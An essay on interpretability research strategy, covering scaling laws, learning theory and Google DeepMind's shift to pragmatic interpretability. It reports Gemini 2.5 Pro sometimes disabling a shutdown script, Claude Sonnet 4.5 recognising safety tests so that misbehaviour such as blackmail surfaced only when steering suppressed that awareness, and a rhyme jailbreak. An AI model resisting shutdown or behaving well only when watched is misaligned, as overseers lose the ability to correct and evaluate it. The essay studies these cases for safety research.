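Biologists expect to learn something about people by studying mice because both species inherited most of their genes, and much of their anatomy, from a common ancestor. Shared ancestry is probably also why Olds and Milner's result in rats has held for every vertebrate tested since. The inference often fails in detail, as when a drug cures mice and does nothing for patients, but common descent still gives biologists a reason to expect more similarity between more closely related species.

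Some networks have common ancestors in almost the same sense that organisms do. An instruction-tuned model starts from a base model's weights, so its directions are initially the same, and tools that worked on the base model mostly still work. The lesson from biology passes Hesse's test here because the property it depends on, shared ancestry, is present.

Two models trained separately from random weights have no common ancestor, so they resemble each other for the same reasons that distantly related animals do. Octopuses and vertebrates both evolved eyes with a lens and a retina because they faced the same optical problem, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. But the nerve fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells in an octopus and in front of them in a vertebrate, which gives vertebrates a blind spot that octopuses lack. Someone who had studied only octopus eyes would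 understand what a human eye is for but would be wrong about how its retina is arranged.

For networks, the shared problem comes from the data, the architecture and the training objective. Similar data gives different models a use for the same features, which explains the brackets. A shared architecture limits how the models can use those features. Attention makes it easy to copy a word from earlier in the text, so induction heads are an obvious solution for a transformer but not for every other architecture. The objective determines what is worth computing. Companies can change any of the three, and for reasoning models they changed the objective but kept the architecture. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed work on a wider range of model families as an open problem, and in late 2026 Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers as one.

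Researchers therefore have reason to reuse a particular autoencoder or probe when two models share a common descent, but convergence is only a reason to look for the same kind of feature or mechanism again. To tell which applies, they need to know how a new model is related to the old one, and outsiders often don't. GPT-5.5 may have inherited most of its weights from GPT-5.4 or none of them. If frontier companies often build new releases on an existing base model, findings and tools last much longer than a model's seven weeks at the top. A company's own researchers already know which of its models share a base, and the company could disclose this without publishing any weights.

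## Laws of physics and scaling laws

A finding that held for every network trained in a certain way would stay useful after a company retired one of those networks. Physics has many findings like this. Robert Boyle published his law of gases in 1662, and it applies equally well to argon, which chemists discovered in 1894. Some researchers hope for similarly general laws of deep learning, and Simon and colleagues make the most thorough case that such laws exist.

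They are optimistic because none of the forces at work in training are hidden, so researchers don't need new instruments to find them. The remaining obstacle is complexity, since a huge number of weights change together on data nobody can describe simply. Physicists have dealt with this kind of complexity before. Nobody can follow every molecule in a litre of air, but a short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature.

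Learning mechanics, a proposed theory, would describe how data, task, architecture and learning rule determine changes in a network's weights, much as classical mechanics describes how forces move bodies. It should start from the training procedure, make numerical predictions that experiments can refute, and specify where it stops applying. Like the theory of gases, it would mostly describe coarse quantities rather than individual weights.

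### Evidence for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence. One is that theorists can already solve some simple networks exactly. In a deep linear network, each layer multiplies its input by weights and does nothing else. The smallest example has two weights, outputs w₂w₁x and has to learn to multiply x by some number s. With a squared-error objective, very small training steps and equal starting weights, the product a = w₁w₂ follows

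da/dt = 2a(s − a)

so it grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off at s. If a starts at 0.001, it gets halfway to its target after 1.3 units of time when s is 3, but only after 3.5 units when s is 1. A larger linear network can therefore learn the parts of a task one after another, strongest first. Ordinary networks often show a similar order, learning simple functions before complicated ones.

Theorists also simplify networks by imagining infinitely many neurons in each layer, just as physicists derive the ideal gas law by imagining infinitely many particles. This simplification revealed two kinds of training. In "lazy" training, the weights barely move and the network keeps the features it had at random initialisation, although its output changes a lot. In "rich" training, the features themselves change. Real networks show both, depending partly on how researchers scale the output. Simon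 and colleagues compare lazy training to metal that springs back after a small force, and rich training to metal that a larger force has permanently bent.

The third line of evidence is a set of simple empirical laws. One concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the training objective around the current weights. When researchers compute each update from the whole dataset, sharpness typically rises to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Along a direction where the objective is ½sθ², each step multiplies θ by (1 − ηs), so when s exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. If η is 0.1, the threshold is 20, and an s of 25 gives a factor of −1.5.

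Theory has also begun to explain how to choose hyperparameters. Engineers can now tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a much wider one, if they scale other quantities according to the theory. Simon and colleagues compare such results to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be smooth or turbulent without solving for the flow.

Finally, different networks often behave alike. Their representations can be similar, and image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

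Learning-rate transfer is the most persuasive of these examples because engineers can use it on large models. The exactly solved networks are much simpler than a language model. Most of the evidence is also about how fast or how well networks learn, and little of it is about what they compute.

### What interpretability could gain

Simon and colleagues think the theory could help interpretability researchers test their assumptions. Many interpretability methods assume that features correspond to directions, that mechanisms occupy particular parts of a network, that only a few features matter on any one input, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. A sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions even if features don't correspond to directions or many features matter at once. A theory that derived these properties from the data and the training procedure could show when to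 trust the list.

A theory of deep learning might explain why mechanisms form in neural networks. Interpretability researchers have mostly described the finished mechanisms. Their findings would give theorists things to explain, as they already have with the network that does modular addition by representing numbers as points on a circle.

The paper answers five objections. The first is that decades of work have not produced a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that today's networks are recent, experiments on them are fast, and major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that language models are too complicated. They reply that a theory of one component, such as the learning rate, can be useful without a theory of the whole. This is their best reply because they can point to results.

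Others object that people care about a model's behaviour, which is far removed from the movement of its weights. Simon and colleagues agree, and expect to need a "psychology" and a "biology" of models as well as a physics. This is a large concession, because even a complete learning mechanics would leave most of interpretability's work undone. Critics also say that the field really needs a theory of data, and Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both that and a learning mechanics.

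The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect that breakthroughs will at first come from people working with AI, though this forecast could be wrong. They also answer that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, which doesn't depend on that forecast.

### How large should a model be?

Scaling laws are the empirical laws with the most influence on practice. They relate a model's size, data and compute to its loss, the error score that training reduces. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power of each. Doubling a model's size, for example, multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The researchers compared their equations to the ideal gas law and hoped someone would find the underlying "statistical mechanics".

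They also asked how to spend a fixed amount of compute. Training takes roughly

C ≈ 6ND

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens of text. A company can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as C^0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that it grows as about C^0.5.

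Under the first law, the best way to use ten times the compute is to train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Under the second, model size and the amount of text should both grow by a factor of 3.2. With a thousand times the compute, the best model size is 155 times as large under the first law and 32 times as large under the second.

Companies had been following something like the first law. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. Training it took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and it outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

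One of their three methods shows where such an exponent comes from. They fitted the loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the costs of having too few weights and too little text. Minimising L for a fixed C gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

The third method's fitted values, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, give an exponent of 0.46. The other methods gave 0.49 and 0.50. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the third method and disputed its reported uncertainty. A corrected fit gives 0.51.

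### Why the exponents disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap largely to the learning rate, which engineers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so a run stopped early had not yet benefited from the lower rates. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024 and found that it accounted for little of the gap.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap between the two exponents to how weights were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding weights, which translate between words and activations. These are a small share of a large model but most of a tiny one. Suppose the best models for two compute budgets have 10 million and 100 million weights, including 8 million and 20 million embedding weights, and the larger model trains on ten times as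 much text. Model size grows 10-fold and compute 100-fold, so the exponent relating size to compute is 0.5. Without the embedding weights, size appears to grow from 2 million to 80 million, or 40-fold, and compute 400-fold, so the exponent becomes log 40 / log 400, or 0.62.

Measuring compute differently also changes which model looks best for a given compute budget. When Pearce and Song accounted for this and simulated Hoffmann's law over the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues studied, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five very small models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary weights. In Kaplan's units the relation isn't strictly a power law, because the exponent changes with size.

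Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked at a larger scale, with over 900 training runs and models of up to 901 million weights. Using two collections of web text, they reproduced Kaplan's procedure and then corrected it in stages. Their starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues initially measured 0.88, then got 0.73 after adjusting for batch size, the amount of text used in each training step.

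| Procedure | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each budget | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, this was often longer than the optimal length of the whole training run, so they had to be trained on extra text to complete it. As a result, small models seemed to need more data than they do, and it seemed that additional compute should go mainly into making models larger.

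Using the same large batch for every model caused a similar problem, because the smallest models took only a few hundred steps at their best compute budgets. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. The final row has no learning-rate decay, which shows that Hoffmann's result does not require it.

When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's procedure, the power law fitted their estimates of the best model size almost perfectly (R² of 0.998 and 0.999), so nothing in the original measurements would have looked wrong. All three errors shrink as models grow, and together they produced a clean trend with the wrong slope. The straight line was partly a product of how the researchers had trained and measured their small models, yet people often conclude that they have found a law when they see a straight line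 over several orders of magnitude.

### What is settled in 2026

For transformers trained on text, an exponent near 0.5 has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the weight counts and found that the main results held even when the errors were sizable. But Porian and colleagues mention an exponent of 0.35 for multilayer perceptrons, and one of 0.578 that DeepSeek found on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek attributed its result to the quality of the text, while Porian and colleagues, who got 0.52 on the same collection, suspect that DeepSeek's models were trained on some of it more than once.

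The equation for the loss is less secure. Hoffmann's adds separate terms for size and data, which implies that more text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it doesn't, and raised the sum to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is Hoffmann's equation. On runs well beyond those used for fitting, the new equation cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% in one dataset, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in another. At the scale of frontier models, the two equations' predictions for the best number of tokens per weight differ by a factor of 100. The new equation matches the measured ratios more closely, but those measurements come from much smaller models.

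A company may also have good reasons to ignore the optimum, which minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers train smaller models on far more text than the law's optimum because small models are cheaper to run.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) distinguishes the exponent for the best model size from the exponent for how fast loss falls with compute. Pearce and Song give the second exponent as 0.057 for Kaplan and 0.178 for Hoffmann. Much of the difference comes from whether researchers first subtract E, the part of the loss that training cannot reduce. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and E is 2.0, the total loss has dropped by a sixth, but the reducible part has halved.

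Researchers disagree about whether these exponents are universal. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that they are fixed, and that architecture and data change only the coefficients. On this view, at the best allocation, loss falls with compute with an exponent of 1/6 (about 0.167), close to Hoffmann's 0.178. If α and β were both 1/3, the formulas above would give the same 1/6, and an exponent of 0.5 for the best model size.

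Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found the opposite in a simplified model, where changing the optimiser raised the exponent for model size from about 0.12 to 0.31. They leave open whether this happens in large language models. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports that, in a different toy model, training proceeds differently under different optimisers but reaches the same data exponent of a third, though the exponent could be larger if few examples lay near the boundary between two answers. Toy models can show that either outcome is possible, but not which one holds for language models. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem how to predict the exponents from the data and the design of the network.

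### Laws that hold for one material

A law can be useful without being universal. Under Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the extension. Each spring has its own stiffness, but the exponent is 1 for all of them until the metal begins to deform permanently. If the universality hypothesis is right, scaling laws also share an exponent, while each training recipe has its own coefficients.

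In other engineering laws, the exponent also depends on the material. Under repeated loading, a crack in a metal part grows at a rate

growth per cycle = c (ΔK)^m

where ΔK measures how much the stress at the crack's tip varies. The exponent m is about 3 for many steels, so doubling ΔK makes the crack grow eight times faster. For many ceramics it is well above 10. Engineers measure m on small specimens and use it to schedule inspections of large structures, but they would not apply a value from steel to a ceramic.

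An exponent can change even within one material. The pressure needed to push water through a pipe rises in proportion to the flow rate when the flow is smooth, and nearly with the square of the flow rate when it is turbulent. Engineers use the Reynolds number to predict which rule applies. Neural networks may have a similar division, since *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that scaling exponents can depend on whether a network is learning features (rich training) or not (lazy training). A learning mechanics that could predict which exponent applies to a new training recipe would be very valuable.

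The gap between Kaplan and Hoffmann was different because better procedures removed most of it. It was as if a laboratory had weighed its small steel specimens incorrectly and heat-treated them badly, then attributed the results to their size.

Physicists can extrapolate from small experiments because the material stays the same. The ideal gas law also carries over from one gas to another, because molecules in a thin gas rarely interact and their details hardly matter. By Hesse's test, we can extrapolate in the same way for networks only as far as their details hardly matter either. Extrapolation works within one training recipe if researchers train models of every size equally well. But AI companies keep changing their architectures, optimisers and data, and nobody has shown that these details stop mattering. The safe course is to measure again for each new recipe, and the compute this requires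 is falling. Videau and colleagues got accurate predictions with about a tenth of the usual compute by varying data only for the smallest models and size only for the shortest runs.

### Averages and rare failures

Loss is an average over a great deal of text, and it is uncertain how much people could learn about a model's safety from any average. *Interpretability through two lenses* prompted an exchange about this in August 2025. The post argues that features and circuits add complexity instead of removing it, since researchers train extra networks to produce millions of features and then have to interpret them all. Thermodynamics, by contrast, reduced countless molecules to a few variables such as pressure and temperature. The writer hopes for a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

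A commenter replied that dangerous failures are more likely to come from narrow exploits and odd correlations than from one overall quantity drifting past a threshold. These exploits and correlations are at the same level of detail as the features and circuits that the post describes as messy. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training, a variable averaged over millions of weights will not reveal that weakness. The commenter also thought that a variable is valuable only if people can steer it easily and predictably. They added that physics includes abrupt changes, such as phase transitions, as well as smooth laws.

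The arithmetic supports the commenter. If a fault adds 10 to the loss on one token in a million, the average loss rises by 0.00001. If the average is 2, doubling the model's size lowers it by about 0.1 under Kaplan's law, 10,000 times as much. Some harmful behaviour would not affect the loss at all, because loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, not what it does for a user. Kaplan and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2020, comparing loss to economic growth, which does not show the particular technologies behind it.

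The writer replied that the second law was only meant to illustrate how a principle can guide research without being precise or practical, as when physicists rule out perpetual motion. This defence is better than it may seem, because the ban on perpetual motion applies to every machine, however unusual its design. An equally strict law for language models would cover the rhyme too. But the post proposes no such law. The regularities it cites, such as similar paths through training, describe only how networks typically behave.

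Simon and colleagues likewise prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case. This preference suits a theory of training, and such a theory could still contribute to safety by showing when interpretability tools are reliable. Engineers who maintain aircraft combine a general law with inspection of each aircraft. They use the law of crack growth to predict how long a crack of a given size will take to become dangerous, but they have to inspect the wing to find the crack.

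## Basic or applied: Google DeepMind's change of course

An airline can have both a theory of cracks and regular inspections, but a small interpretability team has to decide how to divide its time between basic and applied research. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in a post that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work on whatever seemed most likely to make advanced AI safe, using the simplest methods that worked. The post started an argument about how much basic research the field should do, and several replies appealed to the history of science.

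### A year of sparse autoencoders

In a progress update from before the change, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team spent most of 2024 on this work. It measured progress by how closely an autoencoder reproduced a model's activations with a given number of active features. The team's designs improved on this measure, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful, or how much a slightly lower error would help. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

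The team learned more once it asked what the autoencoders were good for. One test compared two ways of detecting harmful requests. A linear probe gives each input a score,

score = w · h + b

where h holds the model's activations, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. Such a probe can pick up accidents in its examples. If most of the harmful requests happen to be short, it may learn to flag short requests. A probe that sees only a few autoencoder features, one of which might represent harmful intent itself, should be less prone to this mistake. The team therefore expected it to do better on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

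It did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also take little compute, according to the team's write-up of its negative results (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor datasets, but that simple methods without them did about as well. One likely reason is that an autoencoder's reconstruction always misses part of h, and a probe that reads only the features can't use what is missing.

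Nanda concluded that autoencoders work well when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but less well than simpler tools when researchers already have a concept in mind. For example, researchers used autoencoders to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing, without having searched for this specifically. Later evidence is less favourable even for this kind of open-ended search. In the AuditBench tests, autoencoders did little to help an AI agent find hidden behaviours, although the agent may have used them badly.

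These tests show that the autoencoders of 2024 lacked a practical advantage the team had expected by then, not that a complete, readable description of a network's activations is impossible. The team stopped prioritizing autoencoders because they did not seem useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

### Proxy tasks and two-week limits

To avoid another such year, the post recommends starting from a "North Star", a long-term goal that matters for safety, and then finding a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models where success should indicate progress towards that goal. For example, the goal might be to ensure that future models aren't behaving well only because they know they are being tested. The proxy task could then be to make a current model less aware of tests and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers should ask whether success on the proxy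 task would convince them that they were closer to the goal. Lower reconstruction error would not, because it has no clear connection to any such goal.

Nanda denies that his team now does applied interpretability. In applied research, the task is the goal, whereas a proxy task only helps researchers check whether they have learned something true and useful. A proxy task can even test pure understanding, for example when researchers use a hypothesis to predict what an intervention will do and then try it. The post also counts auditing games as proxy tasks.

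Proxies can fail. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark full of such clumsy lies but miss more careful ones. Barez and colleagues list proxy fidelity among the field's open problems and treat pragmatic interpretability as only one of six research orientations.

The post allows curiosity-driven research but sets a time limit. Researchers choose a promising setting, explore it freely, and check after about two weeks whether they can demonstrate what they have found on a proxy task. If they can't, they try another approach or problem. They may extend the period, preferably only once, and the limit should be longer in areas where experiments are slow.

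It also recommends trying easy methods first and gives an example from the team's own work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it received a notice that asking for the next problem would cause it to shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

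*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* sets a similar standard. Its checklist for successful research includes beating baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, and getting results that hold across different settings and random seeds. This standard is sensible for a tool but can be harsh for an explanation, because a method that reveals how a model works has to compete on score with methods that reveal nothing. If only the score counts, researchers may stop asking what they learned about the model.

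### A model that recognised its tests

The post's leading example comes from Anthropic. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it ran tests intended to provoke misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, that conflicts with what the model's developers want. According to the post, the rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests. Fortune (2025) quotes one of the model's replies to safety researchers: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

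Anthropic's researchers responded with steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. In its simplest form, they take two prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation is a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

v = h(test) − h(real)

They then remove some multiple α of this difference whenever the model runs:

h_new = h − αv

If the activations measure 4 along this direction during a test and 1 in real use, steering with α = 1 lowers the test value from 4 to 1. Hua, who worked on a similar project, reports that Anthropic used pairs of prompts that presented a scenario as either fictional or real, and also steered along sparse autoencoder features.

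When the awareness was partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time, according to the post. The autoencoder features had years of effort behind them but worked no better than the simple difference between prompts. Nanda told his audience that the ambitious attempts at reverse engineering had been useless for this task.

The 8% figure needs careful interpretation. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that steering increased misaligned behaviour only in some cases, and that the steered model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Besides awareness of tests, the steering direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case steering could have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. The post mentions this possibility but expresses doubt about it. Later workspace experiments on the same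 model left a similar question open.

The example is also better evidence for simple methods than for proxy tasks. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did the steering, and the post describes Lindsey as wary of relying on objective tasks during research. He prefers to follow his curiosity until he understands what is going on, and uses tasks mainly as a final check. Also, subtracting a direction makes sense only if networks represent concepts as directions. Researchers had explored that idea in word representations long before anyone tested a chatbot for misalignment.

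Repairing one test also did not make later audits reliable. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for those behaviours, but says that finding the most worrying behaviours before release remains difficult. Researchers can use a proxy task to check whether they have solved a problem they know about, but they still have to discover the other problems.

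### A debugger

Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in the same month. Like the DeepMind team, he expects AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to matter far more than today's models, but he expects it to look very different from them. He therefore argues for knowledge that applies beyond current models. Understanding why a safety method works gives researchers some idea which changes would break it; without that understanding, the method may stop working without warning.

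He compares this to the difference between two ways of debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess from those, or use a debugger, which can pause the program and show all its variables. The debugger often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. But it is so helpful because a programmer named the variables and knows what each should contain. Interpretability researchers can already pause a network and read every number in it. They lack the names, which ambitious interpretability is meant to provide. The comparison illustrates how useful full understanding would be, but it is not evidence that anyone can reach it.

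Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from a written explanation and see whether the model still works. They can also replace everything that an explanation of a circuit treats as irrelevant. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to make them gradually stricter. Gao takes the zeros as a sign that there is plenty of room for progress, but a sceptic could equally take them as a sign that the goal is out of reach.

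One commenter thinks people can never fully understand an AI system because it absorbs more of the world's detail than any person could hold. To answer even one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. The commenter still wants ambitious projects to continue because they are more likely to apply to very different future systems. Another suggests that a research programme should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years of work, possibly with a lot of help from AI.

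### Galileo, Newton and Pasteur

David Bau, whose laboratory studies the internals of language models, responded to the post at a conference workshop. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells the story of the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who made lenses for spectacles around 1600. In 1609, Galileo ground lenses from their glass and improved the new spyglass from about threefold to twentyfold magnification. He showed Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, with no practical purpose, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to study what thinking is, because people now have a second example of it that they can take apart.

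Anyone can still check what Galileo saw, whereas the language model in a 2025 paper may have been retired. This difference does little to weaken Bau's argument, because Jupiter's moons refuted the belief that everything in the heavens circles the Earth, and a single counterexample is enough for that. Likewise, if one network does something that philosophers thought only people could do, retiring it doesn't restore the old belief. The analogy holds for questions about what is possible for a mind, but it doesn't support the hope that the mechanism in one model will appear in the next.

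Galileo would also have met a two-week deadline. He first recorded Jupiter's moons on 7 January 1610 and concluded within about a week that they circled the planet. A reader of Bau's essay objected that Galileo hoped to settle a debate about the Earth's place in the universe, rather than being idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the text. His position is now closer to Nanda's than the title suggests, though he still defends questions that have no practical use.

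A commenter on the DeepMind post appealed to Newton and Darwin instead. The commenter imagined asking either of them, before he had his theory, how it would change the world, and then allowing only plans that would pay off within ten years. The commenter thinks such questions steer people away from the most important discoveries. Another participant replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

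The appeal to Newton and Darwin combines two claims. The first is that nobody can foresee what a breakthrough will be good for, which follows from the nature of discovery and should apply to neural networks too. The second is that the benefits are worth waiting for, which depends on the subject staying the same. Newton's laws of motion still applied when engineers launched the first satellite 270 years after he published them. The species Darwin collected on his voyage hadn't been replaced when he published *On the Origin of Species* 23 years after his return. Individual networks don't last in this way, so the case for patience has to rest on finding something that many networks share. The examples are also selective, since Newton spent years on alchemy without comparable results.

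Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thanked Nanda for changing course openly. He has doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and left it out of a list of unsolved safety problems he published in 2021. He thinks the outcome was foreseeable, and that the approach stayed dominant partly because the community was too deferential to admired researchers. His case rests on interpretability's own record, so Hesse's test gives no reason to reject it. But that record is better evidence about methods people have tried than about those they haven't. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends judging the field one claim at a time. By that approach, the 2024 tests are strong evidence against sparse autoencoders as detectors of known concepts, but hardly any evidence against sparse models or probes.

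A position paper at ICML, a large machine learning conference, offers a compromise. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* adopts an idea of Donald Stokes, who wrote about science policy. Stokes noticed that people treat understanding and usefulness as opposite ends of a scale, although research can aim at both, as Louis Pasteur's did. In 1856, a distiller in Lille asked Pasteur why his vats of beet alcohol were going sour, and Pasteur found that a different microbe had taken over the fermentation. The position paper recommends that interpretability researchers likewise choose practical problems but try to understand them deeply, so that their solutions generalise and they know where those solutions will fail.

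Pasteur's results were useful beyond Lille because similar microbes spoil wine, beer and milk, and heat kills them in all three. The lesson therefore applies to interpretability only where models share the cause of a problem. An applied researcher working on Sonnet 4.5 would suppress its awareness of tests, while a use-inspired basic researcher would also ask how training taught it to tell tests from real use. The answer should also help with its successors if they are trained similarly, even if they represent "test" with a different direction.

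The two camps largely agree in principle. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and says part of the field should pursue it, though its own members disagree about how much to do. Its only objection is that researchers probably do too much of this work because they enjoy it, which the team admits is hard to measure. The camps still disagree about how much undirected research to do and how long someone should persist without a result.

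### Which way the differences push

Biologists had to be patient partly because they were waiting for better microscopes and electrodes. That reason is weaker for researchers with complete access to a model. As with the microprocessor, they have the data but don't know what to look for, which is a reason to do basic research of a theoretical kind. Outsiders with limited access also have a reason to do basic research, since they can't steer a closed model but can study general questions on open ones.

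Exact interventions encourage applied research. A doctor needs to understand a drug fairly well before giving it to patients, since a mistake may be irreversible. If steering makes a network worse, researchers can remove the steering vector and get the original model back. They can therefore try a half-understood idea within hours and keep it if it works, as Anthropic did with the difference between two prompts.

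People also make networks, so they can work around some problems. A developer who dislikes a behaviour can train it away without finding its cause, which favours applied work. But people can also make networks that are easier to explain, and the weight-sparse transformers that do this so far are basic research, with small models and distant practical benefits. On balance, being able to make networks favours applied research for anyone with a deadline.

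We know how models are trained, which favours basic research because a training method can outlast the models it produces. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A finding that connects how models learn to what they learn, such as the effect of weight decay on the network that adds on a circle, could apply to every model trained in the same way. A mature learning mechanics would consist of such findings. Companies change their training methods, but they have kept some parts, such as gradient descent, through many generations of models.

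Because models are replaced quickly, a finding about one model soon loses its value, which favours research into general findings. But general findings usually take longer, and a long study may end after the model it examines has been retired. A simple calculation can show which effect is larger.

### How long a finding stays useful

Suppose each model lasts L months, and a finding survives each replacement with probability p. A study that begins when a model comes out and takes t months, with t no longer than L, leaves L − t months in which to use the finding on that model. The finding then applies to the next model with probability p, to the one after that with probability p², and so on. The expected number of useful months is

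(L − t) + Lp + Lp² + … = L/(1 − p) − t

If L = 6, which is close to how long some models have lasted in ChatGPT, a one-month study of a model-specific detail, with p = 0.2, gives 6/0.8 − 1 = 6.5 useful months. A six-month study of something more general, with p = 0.9, gives 6/0.1 − 6 = 54.

Someone who expects AI to change beyond recognition within two years may care only about the first 24 months after the study begins, a period that covers four models. The short study still gives about 6.5 useful months, because its finding will almost certainly have expired before the 24 months end. The long study gives no useful months for the first model and 5.4, 4.9 and 4.4 for the other three, which total about 14.6 when added before rounding.

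| | One-month study, p = 0.2 | Six-month study, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful months, no time limit | 6.5 | 54 |
| Useful months within 24 months | 6.5 | 14.6 |
| Per month of research, no time limit | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Per month of research, within 24 months | 6.5 | 2.4 |

Per month of research, the general study is worth more than the short one if we count all future use, but far less if we count only two years. It overtakes the short study after about six and a half years. Two people could therefore agree on everything about networks and still disagree about basic research because they expect different things from the next decade.

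The comparison per month slightly favors the short studies, because it assumes that each one starts on a new model. If a team does six short studies in a row on the same model, the first finding is useful on that model for five months, the second for four, and the last not at all. The six findings give a total of 24 useful months instead of 39. The long study catches up after a little over three years, but within 24 months it gives only 14.6 useful months, compared with 24 for the short studies.

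The result depends even more on p. Nobody has measured it, and the evidence from successor models suggests only that methods survive better than circuits do. If p for the long study is below about 0.87, the short study gives more per month of research even with no time limit. At p = 0.6, which may still be optimistic for a finding about a mechanism, the long study gives only 1.5. A slow study therefore has to produce a finding that survives nearly every replacement, not just a somewhat more general one.

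Shorter model lives reduce the yield of both studies. If models last three months instead of six, the short study's yield falls from 6.5 to about 2.75 useful months per month of research. Within 24 months, the long study's yield falls only from 2.4 to 1.9, assuming that its finding has to survive two replacements before the study ends. The gap narrows because a model-specific finding loses most of its useful life, but the short study still yields more.

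The calculation unrealistically assumes that every study succeeds, no finding is useful until its study ends, all models last equally long, p never changes, and a finding that fails once never becomes useful again. Real basic research often fails, which would lower the long study's figures. The calculation also treats all useful months as equally valuable. The weeks before a release, when a company must decide whether it can trust its tests, are probably worth more than a typical month, which favours applied work. But the calculation also leaves out the further findings that a general finding can lead to, and counting them would favour basic research.

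### Research that AI agents can run

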